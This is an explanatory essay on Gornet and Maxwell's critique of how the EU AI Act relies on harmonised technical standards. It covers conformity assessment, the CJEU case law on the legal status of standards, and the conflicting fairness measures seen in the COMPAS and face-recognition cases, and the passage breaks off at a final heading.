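# Gornet and Maxwell on the EU AI Act's reliance on technical standards

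## What the article claims and how the AI Act uses standards

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI, in force since 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes, such as hiring, that the Act lists as risky to health, safety or fundamental rights. Fundamental rights are those in the EU Charter, including non-discrimination, privacy and a fair trial. To make these duties specific enough for engineers to apply, the Act relies on a method that the EU already uses for toys and medical devices. The law sets general aims, private organisations write technical standards that supply the detail, and the maker puts a CE mark on the product to declare that it meets the applicable EU laws.

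Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, researchers at Télécom Paris, doubt that regulation through technical standards suits fundamental rights. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), they describe the AI Act as the first attempt to bring such rights into a product-safety scheme. They argue that technical standards cannot be used to certify respect for a right, because violations depend too much on context and a court has to establish them. They add that private standards bodies lack the expertise and the democratic standing to set such standards. They think standards can still provide a common vocabulary, agreed ways of measuring, and good internal procedures, but should never fix an acceptable level of discrimination or settle a trade-off between fairness and performance.

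The journal *Internet Policy Review* published the article on 16 July 2024. Gornet (2023) had posted a preprint with the same thesis, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, on the French open archive HAL on 23 October 2023. The later version also covers a March 2024 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on public access to standards. Gornet and Maxwell worked from the text of the AI Act that the European Parliament endorsed in March 2024, and they describe the Council as yet to adopt it. The final Act had appeared in the EU's Official Journal four days before their article did. The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended Act as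 a single text, and two of the article's statements need correcting against it.

### The method in use since 1985

In 1985 the member states agreed on a "New Approach" to product rules. Earlier directives had tried to write the technical detail into the law, which was slow. Under the New Approach, the law sets only "essential requirements", which are the general duties a product must meet, and leaves the detail to standards. The current form of this scheme is called the New Legislative Framework, and Regulation 1025/2012 governs standardisation under it.

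A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission starts the process with a standardisation request, a formal decision in which it asks one or more of three recognised organisations to write particular standards. The organisation may refuse. If it accepts, its experts draft the text, and the Commission assesses the result against the request and the law. If satisfied, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. Publication gives the standard its legal effect, called the presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that a product following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Because the presumption applies only to those requirements, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires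 the drafters of the AI Act standards to attach an annex to each one, matching its clauses to the articles of the law.

The maker works out which EU laws apply to its product and carries out the conformity assessment, which checks that the product meets their requirements. It then compiles a technical file, signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark. For some products, the check must be done by a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a member state and usually a private company. No public authority approves the product before it goes on sale.

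Following a harmonised standard is voluntary, and a maker may meet the law by any other technical route. The article's abstract blurs this point by describing the AI Act as requiring providers to test their systems against harmonised standards. In the body of the article, Gornet and Maxwell correctly treat the standards as voluntary, but argue that hardly anyone can afford to take another route. Their main reason is the burden of proof. When a maker follows a harmonised standard, the presumption of conformity leaves it to the authorities to disprove conformity, as the European Commission explains in its public guidance on AI standards. A maker that takes its own route has to prove conformity at its own expense, with no certainty that the authorities will agree.

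Gornet and Maxwell also draw on Advocate General Medina, who advised the Court of Justice in the case on access to standards. Medina thought that no manufacturer would take that commercial risk and that harmonised standards had no realistic alternatives. The recognised organisations concentrate on harmonised standards, and other private bodies have no financial incentive to compete with them. Some product laws add a further incentive by letting a manufacturer that applies the standards do without a notified body. The argument is persuasive for products in general, but this last incentive is missing for most high-risk AI.

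### Who writes the standards

The three recognised organisations, all private associations, are CEN, CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) and ETSI (for telecommunications). For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request only to CEN and CENELEC and told them to take ETSI's work into account. The two had already set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence, JTC 21, in June 2021.

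To take part, an expert applies to a national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, and the expert's employer normally pays the membership fee. The expert can then ask to join the European or international working groups. Companies, research institutes and public bodies send experts, and some experts take part independently. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers and counsellors but do not draft the standards.

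CEN and CENELEC can adopt international standards as European ones. CEN cooperates with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) under the Vienna Agreement, and CENELEC with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) under the Frankfurt Agreement. Gornet and Maxwell report that almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC. They find this troubling because industry is the largest group of participants at ISO, and because associations of consumers, workers and small firms have no official right to take part there.

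Both points are somewhat weaker when applied to the AI Act. The evidence on ISO's membership comes from a 2004 survey, and the two percentages cover everything that CEN and CENELEC publish, not just harmonised standards. More importantly, the European Commission instructed the drafters in 2025 not to base AI Act standards on ISO or IEC texts unless these fit the Act's purpose and approach. It has already judged one prominent candidate, ISO/IEC 42001, unsuitable. This 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation has goals and definitions that do not match the quality management system in the Act, so the Commission asked for a new European standard instead.

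Gornet and Maxwell conclude that private bodies run the whole process, from drafting standards to auditing products against them, while the EU institutions only approve and supervise. This is nearly right, but the Act makes an exception for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for the EU's own institutions. When such a system needs outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority does it instead of a notified body.

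### What the AI Act adds

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out the essential requirements for high-risk systems. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for the organisations that use the system, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system from the provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name.

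In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects:

1. risk management systems
2. governance and quality of datasets
3. record-keeping through logging
4. transparency and information for users
5. human oversight
6. accuracy
7. robustness
8. cybersecurity
9. quality management systems, including monitoring after sale
10. conformity assessment

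The list closely follows the law. Three entries come from Article 15, and technical documentation has no entry of its own because the drafters must cover it in the other standards. The Commission replaced the request in June 2025 to reflect the final Act and set a new deadline, but kept the ten subjects.

Protecting fundamental rights is an aim of all ten rather than a separate item, and this is the main novelty. Regulation 1025/2012 mentions health, safety and the environment among the things a technical specification may address, but Gornet and Maxwell found no reference in it to fundamental rights. Article 1 of the AI Act lists these rights alongside health and safety as something to protect. The 2025 request therefore calls for standards that help to eliminate or minimise risks to "health and safety and fundamental rights". It also requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on rights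 and to report on how they kept their standards in line with the law. However, a recital of the same decision still describes harmonised standards as protecting "health, safety and the environment", without mentioning rights.

As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, technical rules of its own that carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. One ground for doing so is that the harmonised standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". The power is optional, and the Commission can use it only if it has cited no harmonised standard covering the requirement and expects to cite none within a reasonable period. Gornet and Maxwell overstate the provision when they write that the Act tasks the Commission with drafting such rules.

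### From requirements to CE mark: a CV-screening system

The AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use in Annex III. From 2 December 2027, a company that sells software for ranking job applications, for example, will therefore have to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 before it can put a new product on the EU market.

In the first scenario, the Commission has cited harmonised standards for all of these articles, and the company follows them clause by clause. It sets up a process for identifying risks, including the risk that the software gives lower scores to women or people with career gaps. It examines its training data for bias. If other data are not enough, the amended Act allows it to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, for this purpose under strict safeguards. It builds in logging, writes instructions for employers, designs the product so that a recruiter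 can overrule the ranking, and measures and declares the software's accuracy.

For this product, the company then does the conformity assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, that its technical documentation meets the requirements, and that its design process matches the documentation. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. Because customers reach the software online, the CE mark can be a digital one in the interface. Once the company has registered itself and the system in an EU database, it may begin to sell. If it later modifies the system substantially, it will need a new assessment.

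Without harmonised standards, the company would face the same requirements and follow the same procedure. It would still assess itself, sign the declaration and affix the CE mark, with no notified body involved. But it would have to decide for itself what counts as adequate bias testing or sufficient accuracy, and document how its solutions satisfy each article. If an authority later questioned the product, the company could not rely on a presumption of conformity, apart from a narrow one in Article 42 for systems trained and tested on data that reflect the setting of their intended use. If the Commission had adopted common specifications, the company could follow those or justify that its own solution was at least equivalent. An employer could not tell from the CE mark which of these routes the company had taken.

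### Two corrections

The example does not fit the article's general account of Article 43, the provision on conformity assessment. Gornet and Maxwell write that the choice between self-assessment and third-party assessment depends on whether Annex III lists the use and whether the provider has applied harmonised standards. Under the Act, however, the standards affect this choice only for some systems.

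| Kind of high-risk system | Provider fully applies cited standards | Provider does not |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | May choose self-assessment or a notified body | Notified body |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit and policing | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| AI in products under certain EU product laws, such as medical devices | Procedure in the product law; self-assessment where that law offers it to makers who apply standards | Procedure in the product law, without that option |

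The 2026 amendment rewrote only the third paragraph of Article 43, on AI in regulated products, so it did not cause the discrepancy. It kept that paragraph's link between standards and self-assessment, and clarified that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body. The European Union confirms in a recital of the amendment that, within Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve notified bodies.

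The correction means that providers of hiring software are under less pressure to adopt a standard than companies in the product sectors from which the article generalises, because they never faced an outside audit that adopting one would let them avoid. It also strengthens Gornet and Maxwell's concern about companies judging how their own products affect people's rights, because providers assess themselves for nearly all Annex III uses whether or not a standard exists. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses by a delegated act.

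The other correction concerns Article 27, on the fundamental rights impact assessment. This is a written analysis of who a system may affect, what harm it may do them, how humans will oversee it and what will happen if the harm occurs. Gornet and Maxwell say it will be mandatory for the high-risk systems in Annex III, but the duty is narrower. It applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system, if they are public bodies or private entities providing public services. Other private deployers must do the assessment only if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Critical infrastructure is exempt. The 2026 amendment also lets deployers reuse or refer to parts of the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law may already require of them.

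So a city council that buys the CV-screening software must assess its effect on applicants' rights before first use and send the results to the market surveillance authority. A supermarket chain that buys the same software to fill its own vacancies does not have to do this, although it must tell applicants that it is using such a system. In private hiring, therefore, it is mostly the provider that examines the risks to rights before the software is used. It does so under Articles 9 to 15, whose requirements the harmonised standards are to spell out.

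## What the courts have said about the legal status of standards

Gornet and Maxwell object to regulating through standards partly because of commercial pressure. They also argue that harmonised standards have become part of EU law, although the private bodies that write them are not accountable to voters. They base this argument on three disputes before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), over pipe fittings, crushed rock and toys. The rulings support much of the argument, but the article misdescribes two of them.

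### Fra.bo: the rules of a German certifier

Fra.bo, an Italian company, made copper fittings for water pipes and wanted to sell them in Germany. The DVGW, a private German association, writes technical standards for drinking-water supply and certifies products against them. It refused to recognise a test report from an Italian testing laboratory because it had not approved that laboratory. A court in Düsseldorf asked the CJEU whether the DVGW had to respect the free movement of goods, a Treaty rule that until then had bound only states.

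In July 2012 the CJEU held that Article 34 TFEU applied to the DVGW, a private German association that sets standards and certifies products. European Law Blog's *Case C-171/11 Horizontal Effect of Article 34 TFEU* (2012) gives the court's reasons. German law treated products with a DVGW certificate as compliant. A manufacturer could get a report from an independent expert instead, but the cost and administrative trouble made this option "of little or no practical use". Almost all German customers bought certified fittings. The association therefore controlled entry to the German market, whatever its legal form.

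Gornet and Maxwell cite the case to show that harmonised standards can be mandatory in practice because of the presumption of conformity. But the case was about the rules of a national body, the DVGW, and the presumption came from German law. The CJEU said that a private association with such power over a market must not obstruct trade, but it did not say that the association's rules were law. DVGW rules could also conflict with European ones. According to a question tabled in the European Parliament (2007), the DVGW's standard W 534 required a durability test that the European standard EN 681-1 did not contain.

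The mistake may come from Advocate General Medina's (2023) opinion in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission and Others*, a case on access to standards. Medina first describes Fra.bo correctly as a case about national standards, but later cites it as evidence that harmonised standards are mandatory in practice.

The economic reasoning carries over in part, since companies will lean towards any standard that brings a legal presumption when the alternative is costly. However, the Fra.bo ruling also depended on the facts of one market, where there was a single certifier and customers insisted on its certificate. A post on European Law Blog questioned whether the outcome would have been the same if more customers had ignored the certificate or if the alternative had been easier. A provider of CV-screening software needs no outside certificate, and nobody yet knows whether employers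 will insist on software that follows the standards. Medina cites more direct evidence on harmonised standards in general: a 2017 judgment of the General Court, which is the EU's lower court, and a study for the European Commission that found the standards "almost obligatory for most economic players". So the article's conclusion holds for ordinary products, but Fra.bo is weak support for it.

### James Elliott: a cited standard is part of EU law

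The article's central legal claim comes from the CJEU's judgment in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016). James Elliott, a builder, had laid the floors of a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the repairs cost the builder €1.5 million. The Irish High Court blamed pyrite in the rock and found that the sulphur content did not meet the Irish standard. Because that standard reproduced a harmonised European one, EN 13242:2002, the Irish Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether it had the power to interpret the European standard.

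The CJEU held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal. A product that meets the standard is presumed to conform with the law, so it may circulate throughout the EU, and member states may not add requirements of their own. People have to read the standard to know whether a product qualifies for this treatment. The court reached its conclusion even though manufacturers could prove conformity in other ways. It also considered it immaterial that a private organisation had written the text, because the Commission had initiated, managed and monitored the work.

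Gornet and Maxwell overstate the judgment when they write that it treated harmonised standards as acts of the EU institutions. The Advocate General, Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, had proposed this, but the CJEU relied instead on older case law that lets it interpret measures by bodies outside the EU institutions if those measures implement EU law. Medina, who agrees with Campos Sánchez-Bordona, accepts that the judgment left the point open. Gornet and Maxwell also call harmonised standards the equivalent of a legally binding regulation. This is too strong, because the CJEU noted that it may interpret even non-binding measures.

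The rest of the judgment limited the standard's legal effect. The Irish courts did not have to follow the standard on how or when the builder had to prove that the rock was defective. Nor did the presumption of conformity require them to treat the rock as being of merchantable quality under Irish sales law, because the directive behind the standard dealt only with market access. That directive has since been repealed, and the AI Act has wider aims. But if the CJEU reasoned in the same way about AI, an employer could still sue over faulty screening software that complied with every clause of a standard.

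The ruling disturbed the view that standards were voluntary and would never count as EU law. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017) recall in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* that people still thought this self-evident in 2014. In July 2017 the European Parliament called for more control and accountability. The European Commission says it revised its template for standardisation requests after the judgment and wrote guidance for officials on when to cite a standard. It also moved the references to standards from the "C" series of the Official Journal, for information and notices, to the "L" series, for legislation.

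### Public.Resource.Org: who may read the standards

CEN and CENELEC's members sell the text of standards, so after James Elliott people had to pay to read part of EU law. In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three covered toys, including chemistry sets, and one gave a method for testing how much nickel is released by coated objects.

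Under Regulation 1049/2001, on access to documents, an EU institution must refuse access to a document if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission refused on this basis. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), it asserted the standards organisations' copyright and saw no public interest strong enough to outweigh it. The General Court upheld the refusal in July 2021. It found that the applicants had not shown where EU law lays down a constitutional principle of free access to standards, and considered that the Commission did not have to examine whether the standards qualified for copyright.

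The applicants appealed, and Advocate General Medina advised the CJEU, in a non-binding opinion, to overturn the judgment. Her best example was the toy safety directive, which bans substances likely to explode but does not list them. A parent or competitor who wants to know which chemicals a chemistry set may contain, and how much of each, has to consult the standard. She pointed out that the nickel standard was compulsory in the strict sense, because the law says manufacturers "shall" use it, and the Commission conceded this at the hearing. The toy standards were formally voluntary, like those for the AI Act, but Medina thought they too had clear legal effects.

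She also relied on a 2022 judgment about ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions, in which the CJEU held that a standard made compulsory by an EU law binds the general public only if its text has appeared in the Official Journal. She concluded from this judgment and James Elliott that harmonised standards should appear there in full and free of charge. If the standards bodies lost income, public funds could pay for their work, and the Commission already provided up to 35% of CEN's budget.

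On 5 March 2024 the CJEU's Grand Chamber, a large panel for important cases, set aside the General Court's judgment (FRA, *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*) and annulled the Commission's refusal. It reasoned that people may need a standard to check whether a product complies with the law, so there is an overriding public interest in disclosing it. The ruling was narrower than the one Medina had proposed.

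| Question | Medina's opinion | Grand Chamber's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Should the public have access to the four standards? | Yes | Yes, because of an overriding public interest |
| Are cited standards part of EU law? | Yes | Yes, because of their legal effects |
| Does the Commission count as their author? | Yes, alone or jointly with the standards bodies | Left open |
| Can copyright protect them? | No | Left open |
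| Must the full text appear free in the Official Journal? | Yes | Left open |

CEN had intervened on the Commission's side. After the judgment, it and CENELEC emphasised copyright, a question the Court had left open. The headline of their notice *ECJ* (2024), issued the same day, was that copyright protection was "not in question". Danish Standards' *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) repeated the message. Kanevskaia's *Is it really all about the money?*, a case note from Utrecht University, instead summarises the judgment as meaning that harmonised standards should be freely accessible. The two readings are compatible, since people may have a right to read a text that only its owner may sell. But the Grand Chamber's silence on copyright does not amount to approval of copyright protection for harmonised standards.

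Gornet and Maxwell note that this judgment does not address copyright, and that it is unclear whether the Commission must publish every harmonised standard or only disclose those that people request. The Commission now accepts a general duty to disclose standards that form part of EU law. According to the encyclopedia entry *Malamud decision*, people can already read some harmonised standards free of charge after registering.

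### When a draft becomes law

According to the Commission, the duty to disclose under these rulings does not yet apply to the AI Act's unfinished standards. It said in a 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman that a standard has no legal effects until its reference appears in the Official Journal, so a draft is not part of EU law. At the time of the reply, the Commission had not cited any standard for the AI Act.

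The case law supports the Commission on the status of drafts. In James Elliott, the court made the legal effects of a standard depend on publication, and Medina likewise writes that the Commission turns a "preparatory document" into law by citing it. Gornet and Maxwell's description of harmonised standards as law therefore does not yet fit drafts for the AI Act, however much those drafts may influence companies preparing for it.

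The Commission argues that minutes, agendas and experts' contributions are not law either, so the 2024 judgment creates no public interest in disclosing them, and the Commission must refuse access to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. These documents are not law, but the Commission's conclusion needs more support, because the public can have a strong interest in a document that is not law. Medina recalls that the CJEU has required the EU institutions, in principle, to disclose even their lawyers' opinions on proposed legislation, because citizens should be able to scrutinise the information behind a law. It is uncertain whether judges would extend this reasoning to a private committee's papers. The Commission also told the campaign group behind the complaint that it did not hold the minutes and agendas the group wanted.

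### Political and technical responsibility

Gornet and Maxwell hold the Commission, which controls the process from request to citation, responsible for the political choices in standards, and the standards organisations responsible for the technical ones. Medina treats this division as a legal limit. In her view, the Commission may delegate only technical tasks and no political discretion. The Vademecum, the Commission's handbook on standardisation, likewise calls it a "political responsibility" to decide whether a finished standard meets the request.

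In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepts that it must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text. But it says that the standards organisations are responsible for the technical content, and that it cannot interfere with that content as long as the standard follows the proper procedure and satisfies the law. This arrangement causes little trouble for a method of measuring sulphur, but it is harder to defend if a standard for hiring software has to settle which differences between groups of applicants count as bias. If that choice is political, then on Medina's view the Commission could not leave it to CEN and CENELEC at all. This would be a more serious legal problem for the AI Act than weak parliamentary oversight, although the CJEU has not adopted her limit in any of the three cases.

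The Commission's power to refuse a standard is the main safeguard in this system. Gornet and Maxwell doubt that it has the staff and technical knowledge to examine standards thoroughly. Some evidence suggests that this check has worked in other fields. The Commission reports that when it relied on outside consultants to assess standards, quality problems commonly led to rejection or further revision. But we cannot tell from this whether the assessors would notice a poor choice about discrimination.

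### Why a right to object is weaker than a veto

Neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard, and the article concludes from this that democratic oversight is lacking. However, Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012 allows Parliament or a member state to lodge a formal objection if it thinks a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it is meant to cover. If the standard has already been cited, the Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. Medina describes the right to object as covering drafts too. She adds that representatives of the member states scrutinise the Commission's standardisation requests through the EU's committee procedure. Governments therefore have some influence before the drafting starts.

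Suppose the Commission cited a data quality standard whose bias test ignored disabled applicants. Parliament could object that the standard fell short of Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers data. The Commission, having already judged the standard adequate, would then decide whether Parliament was right. If it disagreed, the standard would stay in force. If Parliament had a veto, its vote would be enough to stop the standard. The AI Act gives Parliament a veto over delegated acts, such as one requiring outside assessment of hiring software. A delegated act cannot take effect if Parliament or the Council objects in time.

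The permitted grounds are also narrow, because an objection has to show that the standard fails to meet the law's requirements. If two bias tests both satisfied the broad wording of Article 10, Parliament could not use the procedure to insist on the one it preferred. So Article 11 can help to remove a defective standard, but it gives elected politicians little say over the value choices that concern Gornet and Maxwell most.

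Changing who decides on objections would mean amending Regulation 1025/2012. The Commission published an evaluation of the regulation in June 2025. The Commission's earlier ideas for reform would mostly have increased its own power. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, it sought the power to write common specifications itself, which the AI Act has since given it for high-risk systems. The strategy also urged standards organisations to consider free access to standards, and Medina observed that the Commission was opposing free access in court.

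Judges are unlikely to make up for weak political control. Cuccuru (2018), in *European Judiciary and Harmonised Standards*, argues that the courts have very little room for meaningful oversight of harmonised standards, despite the CJEU's growing involvement. The courts have so far settled that a cited standard has legal effects and that the public may have a right to read it. No case has required them to consider whether a standards body is competent to decide what respect for a fundamental right requires. In the Dublin case, a laboratory could measure the sulphur in the rock, and nobody disputed that engineers should decide how to measure it.

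## Whether a standard can establish respect for fundamental rights

Gornet and Maxwell argue that a standard cannot set a limit for discrimination as it can for the sulphur in crushed rock. Researchers have defined fairness mathematically in many ways, and a system that is fair under one definition may be unfair under another. Choosing one definition for a standard is therefore a choice between values, which lawmakers and judges normally make. A pass mark would go further by setting how much discrimination the law tolerates. Whether a system violates someone's rights also depends on who uses it, for what and on whom, so a regulator or a judge has to decide.

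EU discrimination law supports the point about context. Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated* that Charter rights are neither absolute nor quantifiable, and that anyone applying them must weigh them case by case. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination arises when a seemingly neutral criterion disadvantages a protected group, but an employer can justify it by showing a legitimate aim and appropriate means.

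CV-screening software that marks down applicants who write imperfect German may disadvantage people born abroad. A court might accept this for an interpreter's job but not for a warehouse job. The provider, however, sells the same product for both and affixes the CE mark before it knows about either vacancy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) likewise finds a fundamental mismatch between product-safety law and the protection of rights, which relies on judging proportionality.

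### Why measures of fairness conflict

The claim that choosing a measure is a value choice has a mathematical basis. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers tools that label criminal defendants as high or low risk. Four quantities describe how such a tool performs for a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who go on to reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who reoffend.
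- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk.

Any three of them determine the fourth:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

The relation follows from counting the people the tool flags. It correctly flags a share p × (1−FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1−PPV)/PPV gives the share of the group it flags wrongly, and dividing that by 1−p gives the share of non-reoffenders it flags wrongly.

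Suppose the tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people. It has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both, but the base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| – labelled high-risk | 300 | 180 |
| – labelled low-risk | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| – labelled high-risk | 200 | 120 |
| – labelled low-risk | 300 | 580 |
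| PPV | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| FNR | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| FPR | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (about 17%) |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. Yet someone in group A who would never reoffend is more than twice as likely to get that label as a similar person in group B. The designer could raise group B's false positive rate to match group A's 40% by wrongly flagging 280 people instead of 120, but the label would then be right for only 180 of 460 people in group B, or 39%, against 60% in group A. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but as long as the base rates differ and the label is sometimes wrong, the designer has to give up one kind of equality.

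Statistical parity, another definition, requires the tool to flag the same share of each group. The tool fails this too, because it flagged 500 people in one group and 300 in the other. Chouldechova considers statistical parity hard to justify for predicting crime but well suited to employment, where the law may require equal proportions. So even an expert who knew all the measures would need to know what the tool will be used for before recommending one.

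### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that Northpointe sold to American courts. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The news organisation treated every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending.

| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
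|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe denied this, and its *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, Equivant, objects that the error rates ignore the groups' different base rates. Northpointe preferred to judge COMPAS by predictive parity, meaning that a high score is equally reliable for both groups, and COMPAS roughly met that standard.

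Chouldechova showed that each side could be right about its own measure. By her relation, if white defendants had had the same PPV and FNR as black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the gap between 45% and 23%. COMPAS also missed a larger share of white reoffenders, which the difference in base rates did not require.

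The base rates are open to doubt. ProPublica counted new arrests, which depend on policing as well as crime. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake distorted the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the evidence for ProPublica's measure is somewhat firmer than the evidence for Northpointe's.

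COMPAS would probably have met a standard that required predictive parity, but it would have failed one that required equal error rates. Gornet and Maxwell use the case to make this point, and here their argument is hard to fault. Whoever drafted such a standard would have had to decide whether it matters more that a judge can rely on the score or that defendants who would not reoffend face the same risk of being wrongly labelled.

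### Measuring error rates in face recognition

The article's other example, face-recognition software, is less clear-cut. The software compares two photographs to determine whether they show the same person. It can wrongly match two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of one person (a false non-match). A false match may lead the police to arrest the wrong person, and a false non-match may stop a traveller at an automatic gate. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms for both errors and publishes measures of how much the error rates vary between groups.

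Gornet and Maxwell contrast measures based on the average error with measures that compare the worst-served group to the best-served one. If four groups have error rates of 1, 1, 1 and 5%, the average is 2%, exactly as it would be if every group had 2%. The average hides the group that fares badly. The worst-to-best ratio reveals it, but if the error rate in one of the better-served groups then falls to 0.5%, the ratio doubles although nobody is worse off. Two other measures behave more steadily:

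| Measure | 2, 2, 2, 2% | 1, 1, 1, 5% | 0.5, 1, 1, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Worst ÷ best | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Worst ÷ geometric mean | 1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Gini coefficient (0 = equal, 1 = all errors in one group) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The steadier measures weaken the example. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports the worst-to-best ratio, compares the worst group with the mean, and gives a measure of spread and the Gini coefficient. None of these measures is a plain average, which would hide the badly served group. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST favoured the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean in 2022, although it found no measure perfect for the task.

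Some of the difficulty is therefore technical, and statisticians can reduce it. In *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) tested two proposed fairness measures on the error rates of 126 algorithms. One, from NIST scientists, used the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's, so it had no upper limit and could not be calculated if any group had no errors. The other, from the Swiss Idiap Research Institute, used differences between error rates. False matches are so much rarer than false non-matches that they barely affected this measure until the researchers gave them 99% of the weight. Howard, Laird and colleagues proposed a Gini-based measure that avoids the faults of both.

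But they also showed how a company could use the coefficient to cheat. If three groups suffer 5, 5 and 10 errors, the coefficient is 0.25, but merging the first two into one group with 10 errors reduces it to zero. Someone still has to decide which groups to compare, and whether a wrongful arrest counts for more than a delay at the border. Better statistics do not settle these questions, so the article's conclusion holds even though its illustration is weak.

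### Misread CE marks and ethics washing

Gornet and Maxwell also fear that the CE mark will give such choices too much authority. They cite two medical products that carried the mark and turned out to be seriously defective, PIP breast implants and the Pendra glucose monitor. They also cite ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, and the Swedish research institute RISE. ANEC reported in 2012 that people often take certification as a guarantee of safety, and RISE wrote in 2022 that people find it hard to understand what the mark represents. The Commission's guide to product rules describes the mark as a key indicator of compliance but not proof of it.

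Gornet and Maxwell infer from this that people will take a CE mark on an AI system to mean that it respects their rights. This is plausible but untested, since the two scandals involved physical defects and the research on how people understand the mark covered it in general. The people affected by a system may also not see its mark. Job applicants, for example, will rarely see the mark on an employer's screening software. The more likely harm is that a personnel department treats the mark as clearance and stops checking whom the software rejects.

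Gornet and Maxwell also worry about ethics washing, in which a company uses selective evidence to present its product as ethical. The company can publish only the measure by which its system looks fair, and the claim gains legitimacy if that measure appears in a standard. Meding calls the same practice "fairness hacking".

A case from face recognition shows how much the choice of measure matters. In 2022 Corsight AI claimed leadership in reducing bias, announcing equal false match rates for men and women across its Black and white test groups. Biometric Update reported that in NIST's results, which covered more groups, the company's worst false match rate was 20.63 times the geometric mean. This ratio ranged from about 6 to over 300 across all vendors, so Corsight's was far from the worst, and its ratio for false non-matches was 1.01, close to parity. A buyer who saw only the announcement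 would still have missed a large disparity in false matches.

A standard could make this harder by requiring companies to report results in full. ISO/IEC 19795-10 (2024), a standard for biometric systems, covers how to estimate and report differences in performance between demographic groups. It includes methods for calculating both differences and ratios, because the choice affects how large a gap appears. For example, false match rates of 1% and 3% differ by two percentage points or by a factor of three. The standard also covers sample sizes, statistical uncertainty and how to report the test population.

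*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) goes further and proposes fairness standards that would entitle companies to advertise a badge of trustworthiness, backed by enforceable law for high-risk AI. Customers would again risk misreading the result, because the badge would show that a company had passed but not which measure of fairness was used.

### What the authors would put in a standard

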